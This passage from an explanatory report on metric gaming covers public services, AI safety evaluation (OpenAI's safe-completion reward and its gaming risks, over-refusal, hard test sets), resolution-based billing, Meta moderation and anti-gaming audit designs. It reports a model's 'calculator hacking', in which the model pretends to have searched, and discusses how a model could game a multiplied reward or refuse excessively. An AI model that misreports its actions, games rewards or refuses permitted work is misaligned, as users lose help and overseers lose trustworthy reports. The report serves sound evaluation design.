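| Average waits in emergency departments, 2019 | Other hospitals, but not a randomised test | The pandemic interrupted it |
| Progress 8, 2016 | No | Exams and grades changed at about the same time |

Replacing a cut-off with an average removed much of the reason to concentrate on cases near the cut-off. But people still decided how to classify each case and which cases to count. Ambulance staff could upgrade a call to Category 2, and schools could choose easier qualifications or remove a pupil who would lower the average. The new measures therefore needed further changes within about two years.

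The same could happen at the insurer, although this is only an analogy. Suppose it stopped tracking the share of customers who reach a human within five minutes and tracked their average wait instead. Its team would no longer have a special reason to answer just before the five-minute limit, but could still lower the reported average by starting the clock later or leaving out customers who hang up. If the insurer also measured the time from each customer's first message to a solution, before and after the switch, it could tell whether customers were getting help sooner.

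## What happened when AI and online companies replaced one metric with another?

The best-documented change at an AI company came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to classify a request as harmful or not, then either refuse or answer fully. It trained GPT-5 on "safe completions", scoring the safety of the answer rather than the decision to refuse. It also ran a controlled comparison, which most of the public services never did.

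### From refusals to safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full calculations when asked in neutral technical language, but refused outright when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which changed with the wording.

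GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question was neutral, but it named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. This is safer, although someone running a licensed firework display would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3.

Under the new method, the model first learns from example answers that respond fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something else. Reinforcement learning then scores each new reply in three steps:

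1. A reward model rates safety, s, from 0 for a serious breach of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. Minor breaches fall in between.
2. Another reward model rates helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. A reply can earn this directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.
3. The two scores are multiplied, so the reward is h × s.

The table applies this to the pyrotechnics question with invented scores.

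| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safety standards and a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus some borderline technical detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A flat refusal now earns almost nothing, whereas refusal training would have given it full marks if the request counted as harmful.

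### How the two kinds of model compared

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. AI graders scored four replies to each prompt. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The other two models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were real products that differed in many ways.

On dual-use requests, which could have a harmless or harmful purpose, safe-completion training made the model safer in a controlled comparison, and GPT-5 Thinking was nine percentage points safer than o3. On openly malicious requests, GPT-5 Thinking was ten points safer than o3, but the two models in the controlled comparison were about equally safe. Much of that ten-point gain therefore probably came from differences between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 other than safe-completion training.

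The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A metric that only counts failures would not show this improvement. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

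Three to five human reviewers also compared replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model had written which reply.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

As part of the change, OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to allow general information where the old policy called for a refusal. Safety scores based on the new policy are therefore hard to compare with older ones. The human reviewers are a useful check because they didn't see OpenAI's content policy.

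OpenAI designed and ran all of these tests. Outsiders can test the released models with their own questions, but they don't have the ChatGPT prompts or the controlled pair, which provides the strongest evidence.

### What could a model game under the new measure?

The reward in the last row of the first table is slightly higher than in the row above it. Because the reward multiplies the safety score by the helpfulness score, a model can raise it by giving up a little safety for more helpfulness. This is impossible only when the breach is serious, because the safety score is then zero and so is the reward. OpenAI could discourage smaller breaches by making the safety score fall more steeply.

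A model could also learn to produce text that only looks helpful. In the evaluation, a flat refusal scored 1 out of 4 for helpfulness, a reply with safety education scored 2, and one with useful alternatives scored 3. The controlled model's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point, but adding a standard paragraph of advice to every refusal could produce much of that gain. The human reviewers' preference suggests the replies were also better in substance, at least across the whole mix of requests they saw.

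The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe replies. If the old model answered the hardest questions unsafely and the new one answers them safely but vaguely, those questions count only in the new model's average. This could make the new model look less helpful than it is.

Someone could also collect a dangerous procedure in pieces, through several conversations that each seem harmless, and scoring single replies would not detect it. The measure also depends on judging harm, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that AI judges agree much less on harm than on refusals. Yuan and colleagues report no sign that GPT-5 learned any of these tricks, but they did not specifically test for them.

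### How later system cards report safety

OpenAI changed its published metrics more slowly than its training. In 2026 it still reported "not_unsafe", the share of replies that its policy did not forbid, for GPT-5.5 Instant. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the "safe completion rate" as its main metric. That rate covers the model's actions as well as its words, so an agent that declines to commit fraud but then commits it would fail.

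The new name could mislead readers, because any reply the policy doesn't forbid counts as a safe completion. A model that refused everything would therefore score 100%. The Astra card deals with this by plotting safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

In the card, OpenAI still reports how often the model refused to give unsafe help when tested with attacks written in advance to defeat its safeguards. It also warns readers generally not to compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. An outsider therefore can't follow one safety score from GPT-5 to GPT-6 by reading the cards in order.

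### Tests built from past failures

OpenAI also replaced the test questions. Its models had come close to full marks on the older standard tests, so those tests could no longer show much progress. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI introduced the harder Production Benchmarks, which use long conversations based on real use. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that error rates on the benchmarks do not represent average traffic.

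In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. It announced that compliance with its standards had risen from 27% to 92% in difficult conversations involving psychosis or mania, and from 77% to 91% in those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the August and October versions on the Production Benchmarks, including these:

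| Subject of test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The two largest gains were on the two tests that OpenAI created for this update. The update targeted the subjects they cover, so large gains are plausible, but the way OpenAI chose the test cases also favours the new version.

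Suppose two models each handle the same 10,000 conversations and each fail in 100 of them, but only 20 of those failures overlap. If a company builds a test from the first model's 100 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. A test built from the second model's failures would reverse the result. Both models fail equally often, and the second appears better on the first test only because most of its failures are in other conversations.

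OpenAI's case is less extreme, since the August version passed 27% of the psychosis test. But failures on that test fell by about 90%, while OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80% overall. The suicide and self-harm results also vary with the test. The gain was 14 points in the announcement but six and nine points on the two self-harm tests in the table.

A hard test set can show that a developer has fixed known failures, and the developer can rerun it on later versions to check that those failures have not returned.

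In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later tested whether scores on these hard prompts predict the direction of change in real use. Among problems whose frequency in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the hard prompts correctly predicted a rise or fall 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

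Their alternative was to take ordinary ChatGPT conversations with real users, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted how many replies broke the rules. This method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of problem.

For GPT-5.4, replaying traffic was no more accurate on average than assuming that each problem would stay as common as before, partly because many rates had barely changed. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. A replay of a million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, so developers still need hard tests for rare dangers.

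Outsiders can use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When comparing two models, predictions based on WildChat were correct about which would do better 63.9% of the time. Estimates of how often problems occur were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for estimates based on recent private data. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a developer's claims, but they need the developer's own figures to find out how accurate their estimates were.

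### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its OpenAI-based assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024, citing Klarna's press release). The two-thirds figure measures the share of chats the assistant handled, not how many problems it solved.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had gone too far in cutting costs. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", which had lowered quality. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, reported that Klarna would invest in human support and make sure customers could always reach a person.

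The change was limited. Klarna's pilot started with two new agents, who worked remotely and chose when to log in. The company had been outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents all along, and it hoped the new group would eventually replace them. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents.

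Klarna is a weak example of one metric replacing another. Siemiatkowski criticised cost as a measure but did not name a quality measure to replace it or say how far quality had fallen. All the figures came from Klarna, which was preparing to go public, and outsiders could not check them. Siemiatkowski's criticism of his own strategy is still some evidence that the savings had hidden a problem.

### Paying for each resolved conversation

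Some vendors of customer service assistants have replaced a fixed fee with a charge for each conversation the assistant resolves. Intercom, which sells an assistant called Fin, says it was the first to price this way. The client pays nothing when the assistant fails, so the vendor has a reason to improve it, but also a reason to define "resolved" loosely.

Customers rarely confirm that an answer solved their problem, so vendors usually have to infer it. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which the customer confirms, from a "soft" one, where the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom bills for both kinds when its AI agent, Fin, handles the conversation.

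Intercom itself has misstated this rule, telling clients at an event that they would not pay for a conversation if a member of their staff replied after Fin. It later corrected this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a discussion started by bosbeest. Intercom does charge if the customer got an answer and didn't ask for further help, even if an employee then stepped in.

Of the insurer's 1,000 contacts, 800 never reached staff, but the assistant solved the customer's problem in only 500 of those. If the vendor charged £1 for each customer who stopped replying, it could bill £800, and each solved problem would cost the insurer £1.60. Making it harder for customers to ask for a person would increase the bill.

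Zendesk, a competitor, also uses a language model to check whether the assistant dealt with the request if the customer hasn't returned after 72 hours. If the model finds that it didn't, the conversation counts as "contained", and Zendesk does not charge the client for an automated resolution. This should exclude many customers who gave up, but a model that has only the conversation can classify a wrong answer as a resolution. Zendesk also supplies the model that determines what the client pays.

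Intercom cancels a charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation. On Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* that a customer who phones or emails instead won't trigger this correction. One client replied that it had audited its roughly 2,000 conversations a month and found only a handful of false resolutions, mostly because customers had ignored or disliked a correct answer. Another participant warned that a customer might leave happy because Fin had promised a refund, even if the refund never went through.

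These are anecdotes, and evidueMaker was considering selling an auditing product. But the discussion shows that clients, unlike outsiders, can check a vendor's figures against their own email, telephone and payment records.

In March 2026 Intercom changed the metric again (Intercom, *From resolutions to outcomes*, 2026). Fin had begun to handle tasks such as billing disputes, where a client might want it to gather information, take some steps and then pass the case to a person. Under the old rule Intercom earned nothing from such a handover. It now charges for an "outcome", meaning any conversation where Fin completes the action the client set up, including a planned handover.

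The new rule removes a financial reason to keep customers away from staff, but it also makes the number of successes depend on how the client sets up the assistant. If Fin resolves 670 of 1,000 conversations and completes a planned handover in another 100, the number of successes rises from 670 to 770 on the day the rule changes, with no improvement in service. The average resolution rate of 67% that Intercom reported just before the change is therefore not comparable with a later outcome rate. Intercom has not shown whether customers get better help under the new rule.

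### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed a metric it used to rank posts. It had ranked them partly by how long they would keep people on the site, which critics said encouraged passive scrolling. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would instead aim for "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook.

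Facebook turned this goal into points. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, that a like was worth one point, a reaction such as an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30. The points also depended on how close the people's relationship was. Ignoring closeness, a holiday photo with 100 likes scored 100 points, while a post that provoked ten long, furious comments scored 300.

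According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their posts more negative because negative posts now spread further. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since people outside the company changed what they posted in response to its metric.

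Facebook later changed the formula, and by September 2020 it had cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. It had also stopped giving posts about politics and health a boost for being likely to be reshared repeatedly. The company denied that its earlier ranking change was to blame for social division, and the documents don't establish how much of the anger it caused. Facebook could show different rankings to random groups of users, which would give much better evidence than most public services can get. But it kept most of these results private, and outsiders learned about the internal warnings only because an employee leaked them.

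### Meta's campaign against wrongful removals

Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed its emphasis again in January 2025. Zuckerberg said its moderation systems were removing too many harmless posts. Meta loosened some rules, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and limited more of its automatic enforcement to serious violations. It then began reporting how much it had reduced its mistakes.

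In its first report after the change, Meta said it had halved its mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75%. But total removals had also fallen by as much as half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Social Media Today objected at the time that a company that removes half as many posts makes half as many wrongful removals even if it is no more accurate.

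Later that year, Meta published a better measure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Precision doesn't improve just because removals fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The 2025 figures were Meta's first worldwide precision figures, so there is no earlier one to show whether the January change made removals more accurate.

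A company can still raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases. Suppose a site has 1,000 posts that break its rules.

| | Strict policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct removals | 800 | 460 |
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 92% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 200 | 540 |

The cautious policy makes 80% fewer mistakes, but it leaves up more than twice as many harmful posts. That increase should show up in prevalence, which Meta defines as the estimated share of content views where people saw something that broke the rules. The table shows prevalence for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

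| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

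Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported the first two figures, and the rest come from Meta's later reports. Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but reviewers began labelling the samples differently in 2025, so users may not have seen three times as much violence. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would also start using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes the latest figures even harder to compare. Meta described prevalence as steady for most other kinds of content. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, which Meta credits to language models that caught posts its older systems had missed.

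Meta itself measured both sides of this tradeoff. Outsiders can't draw their own sample of everything its users see, but they can count public comments. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report on abuse aimed at American lawmakers, which found 1,800 violent threats before Meta reduced content moderation and 7,600 after. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000.

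Those counts don't necessarily contradict Meta's claim that prevalence was mostly steady. Thousands of abusive comments that few people see would hardly affect abuse's share of all views, but they could still frighten the politicians who receive them. The counts also can't isolate the effect of Meta's decision, because political anger may have been rising anyway. A similar count on a platform that had kept its rules would have helped separate the two effects.

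## Which designs have reduced gaming, and how could they be applied to an assistant?

An independent audit gives outsiders access to a company's records, which they lacked at Meta. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to report good news. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

### Auditors whom the factory does not pay

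Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's chimneys and waste water. The regulator can decertify auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

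With the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
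- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and that 73% of readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% of readings in that range and 59% over the limit.

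The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as ambulance times clustered just below eight minutes. The repeat readings showed no such cluster, which ruled out the honest explanation that plants were saving money by cleaning up only as far as the law required.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

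About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants account for much of this reduction, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

After the reform, the dirtiest plants cleaned up most, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance, so a regulator who looked only at that share would have concluded that the reform achieved almost nothing.

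Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also cannot say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They expect the changes to depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, auditors could have taken the higher fee and reported as before.

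People could still game the new system. Plants knew the dates of the main audit visits and could run their filters properly on those days. Over time, the colleges might also start to collude with the auditors.

By analogy, the insurer's equivalent of a pollution reading is a label, such as "harmless" on a conversation or "solved" on a contact. An industry body could assign outside reviewers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second group re-label 20% of the records. If staff had wrongly labelled ten harmful conversations as harmless, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With three wrong labels it would be only 49%, so this check is better at catching routine falsification than an occasional lie.

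### Measuring at unpredictable times

Honest readings can also mislead if people know when measurements will happen. Many air-pollution monitors in the United States run only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days.

Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been clean. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and the six-day pattern did not appear around sites that measured every day. On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

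The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors that run every third day were off. Among the sites where air was worse on those days, 18% would have gone from meeting the federal standard to failing it if the unmonitored days had counted. The inspectors stress that this does not prove bad intent at any site. They recommended that the EPA stop distributing the monitoring schedule widely and use other pollution data to screen for suspicious sites, and the agency agreed.

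Measuring every day avoids the need for secrecy but costs more. Zou cites EPA figures of about $41,000 a year for a daily site and $21,000 for one that runs every sixth day. Daily measurement still leaves room for gaming, because local agencies operate the monitors and can switch them off. The inspector general found about 4% more pollution when daily sites were off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether shutdowns coincide with days when officials expect bad air.

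A randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan gives stronger evidence for making checks unpredictable. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) compared drunk-driving checkpoints that stayed at the best location with checkpoints that rotated among three locations. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The study also found clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were.

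Surprise inspections do not always help. In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen (2017) randomised hospitals across Denmark to announced or unannounced inspections and found no difference in how well the hospitals met performance indicators. Australia nevertheless made short-notice inspections compulsory for all hospitals after its own trial, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

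The difference is plausibly due to how quickly people can change what the assessor sees. A driver can take another road within minutes, while a hospital cannot retrain its staff in a week. An assistant's operator is closer to the driver, since the operator can change the system prompt in seconds and change it back after the test. The insurer should therefore sample conversations from random hours on every day of the month, which costs little extra if it already keeps the logs. It should also investigate gaps in the logs, which could hide a bad day just as shutting down a monitor for "maintenance" might.

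### Publishing the procedure first and the details later

In 2004 some people in the NHS wanted the government to publish every target, and the exact formula for the ratings, before each financial year. *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) compared this to putting a sign on every speed camera stating when it is on and what speed triggers it. Bevan and Hood wanted more randomness in assessment, even if that made it somewhat less transparent.

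In their 2006 article, Bevan and Hood propose that assessment be transparent "in process and in retrospect but not in real time", so that the whole system need not be secret. In a lottery, for example, the organisers can publish exactly how the draw works without revealing the winning numbers in advance.

For the insurer, this would mean three steps:

1. Before the assessment, publish the rules the assistant must follow, the subjects the test could cover, and the method for choosing and scoring cases.
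2. During the assessment, keep the chosen cases secret from anyone who can change the assistant.
3. Afterwards, publish the questions, answers and scores, and replace the questions before the next round.

Replacing the questions every time is expensive and makes scores harder to compare from year to year. The assessor could reuse some secret questions for several rounds to measure the trend, although these are more likely to leak.

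Bevan and Hood illustrate the danger of a known threshold with Harold Shipman, an English doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below it, and the system would have put innocent doctors under suspicion.

### When does secrecy improve behaviour?

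Secrecy can backfire if the penalty is too small. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with speed traps. If police can cover only a few miles of road and announce which ones, drivers slow down there. If the police hide, drivers slow down either everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the expected fine outweighs the benefit of speeding.

Suppose the insurer can test its vendor on 10 of 100 subjects and charges £1,000 for each failure. If the vendor doesn't know which 10 will be tested, neglecting any one of the 100 costs it an expected £100.

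| Vendor's cost to prepare a subject | Subjects prepared if the insurer announces the 10 | Subjects prepared if the 10 are secret |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | 10 | 100 |
| £300 | 10 | 0 |

When preparation is expensive, the announced test is better because it at least gets ten subjects covered. Lazear similarly concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test requires for students who find learning difficult, but can be vaguer with more able ones. The insurer could also raise the charge to £4,000. Neglecting a subject under the secret test would then cost an expected £400, making it worthwhile again to prepare all 100.

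Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a different benefit of secrecy. They extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a worker who has two tasks and knows, as the employer does not, which one is easier. If the worker knows the pay formula, they can exploit this knowledge and concentrate on the easier task. In the opaque scheme, the employer randomly picks one of two formulas and reveals it only after the work:

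pay = α + β·x₁ + k·β·x₂ or pay = α + β·x₂ + k·β·x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, α is fixed pay, β is the reward for each unit of the favoured task, and k, which is less than 1, sets how much the other task counts. If k = 0 and β = £100, a worker who achieves ten units on one task and none on the other earns a bonus of either £1,000 or nothing. A worker who achieves five units on each earns £500 under either formula. The average bonus is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to balance the two tasks.

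That worker also wants higher pay for accepting any remaining risk. In the model, an open scheme is always better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker cares too little about risk to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk and works for an employer who badly needs both tasks done.

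By analogy, a secret formula might work better for a small team whose bonuses depend on the result than for a large vendor, whose good and bad luck can average out over many contracts. In the model, an employer with many tasks can also save money by measuring and rewarding a random few each time, and the worker still has a reason to attend to all of them. The insurer could calculate basic figures for every metric each month but choose two at random for an expensive check.

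### Is it fair to hide the criteria?

One reasonable objection to secret questions is that people should know the standard before anyone punishes them for missing it. A vendor who loses a contract because of secret questions cannot easily argue that the questions were wrong or irrelevant. Secrecy also gives the assessor the power to choose questions that favour a friend. That danger is greater if the assessor can choose the formula after seeing the results, a case Ederer and colleagues also consider.

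Bevan and Hood reply that students accept unseen exams. Students know the syllabus, and they have a reason to study all of it because they don't know the questions. The comparison works only if the syllabus accurately describes what the exam covers. The insurer can fairly keep its test messages about suicide secret, but not the rule that the assistant must offer a crisis line.

The vendor can challenge the questions if the assessor publishes them afterwards and delays any penalty until the vendor has had time to appeal. The assessor can also lodge the questions and formula with a third party beforehand, to prove that nobody changed them after seeing the results. These steps answer most of the objection when the stakes are financial. They would do much less to protect a customer whose claim an assistant rejected under secret rules, because that customer needs the reasons immediately.

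### Reporting the whole distribution

Reporting the whole distribution removes the extra reward for working on cases near a cut-off and lets auditors look for spikes like those in the ambulance logs. England's current ambulance standards capture part of the distribution by combining an average with a 90th percentile.

The size of a failure should also count, as it did in Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties and cut their pollution the most. If the insurer counts every harmful answer equally, its team has no special reason to fix the worst ones. The insurer could instead publish how many harmful answers were minor, serious and severe, as OpenAI did when it graded GPT-5's unsafe answers.

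The insurer could use the same approach for other metrics. For waiting times, it could report the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the number of customers who hung up. For over-refusal, it could report the rate for each subject, because an average rate of 2% could include a 20% rate for questions about medicines.

Reporting a distribution makes a report longer and gives its writer more figures to choose from, so the insurer should fix the list of figures in advance. A distribution also doesn't help detect false records if they leave it smooth.

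### Reporting two metrics together

Paired metrics work when improving one number dishonestly makes the other worse. At Bristol Eye Hospital, for example, publishing waiting times for follow-up patients could have exposed the cancelled appointments before anyone lost their sight.

AI developers already pair metrics this way, for instance in XSTest and in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. These pairs have exposed models that refuse too much, but that isn't evidence that teams game metrics less when their employer pairs them.

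The pair is more useful if the two sets of requests resemble each other, so for each harmful request, the insurer could write a harmless one in similar words. "Help me word a claim for an accident that never happened" would go with "Help me word a claim for an accident that nobody saw". A filter that blocks certain words will probably treat both alike.

The insurer can then count a pair as correct only if the assistant avoids giving a harmful answer to one request and properly helps with the other. An assistant that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. One that gets each half right 90% of the time scores between 80% and 90% on pairs, depending on how often its mistakes fall in the same pair. The insurer should still publish the two separate rates, since a harmful answer may matter far more than a needless refusal.

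A team can still game the pair by neglecting something neither metric covers, such as how long customers wait. Adding metrics helps only up to a point, because each one costs money and someone has to read the results.

### Measuring outcomes as well as processes

An ambulance service can measure a process, such as its response time, or an outcome, such as whether patients survive. Measuring outcomes makes it harder to meet a target without serving its purpose, but outcomes depend on things that staff cannot control, and measuring them tempts staff to avoid difficult cases.

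New York's published death rates after heart surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were, illustrate both points. By 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. The improvements came almost entirely from hospitals that the state had publicly named as poor performers. Scottish officials designed similar reports to avoid damaging reputations, and hospital staff rarely used them. But public reports also give surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

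Bevan and Hood explain why adjusting death rates for how sick patients are doesn't fully remove surgeons' incentive to refuse risky patients. About 2% of patients who have the operation die, so a surgeon with 100 patients a year would expect two deaths, and a third would raise the rate by half. Refusing a single risky patient can therefore noticeably protect a surgeon's record, even though that patient may have had the most to gain from the operation.

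The insurer should therefore report outcomes for everyone who contacted it, including customers whom the assistant passed to staff. Otherwise the assistant's results would improve whenever it handed over a difficult case. Process measures are still useful because they respond faster and show what needs fixing. A rise in unpaid claims might take months to appear, but the logs would show a broken payment tool the same day.

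### Sending people to look

Inspectors can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. Bevan and Hood cite a study of nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where at least one staff member gave inspectors a useful tip during almost every inspection. They suggest that a visit might also have uncovered the high death rates in children's heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, because staff there were distressed by what was happening.

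In 2016 England's Care Quality Commission had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 health and care providers, so it planned to use statistics to decide which hospitals to visit. Its Intelligent Monitoring tool scored each hospital trust on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. Each indicator added 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk and 2 for an elevated risk, and the tool divided the total by the maximum possible.

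Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors gave after 103 visits.

| Tool's prediction | Inspectors found good or outstanding care | Inspectors found care that needed improvement or was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 |

Inspectors found poor care at 78% of the trusts the tool rated "high risk" and 81% of those it rated "low risk", so it was useless for choosing between them. The tool also put only six of the 13 worst trusts in its highest risk band.

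The formula may be part of the reason. With 150 equally weighted indicators, the worst possible result on one of them adds only 2 ÷ 300, or 0.67 percentage points, to the score, so 149 ordinary results can hide a dangerous ward. Inspectors also make mistakes, and care may have changed in the average 77 days between the score and the visit. Still, the risk of hiding a serious problem is a good reason not to combine an assistant's metrics into one "safety score".

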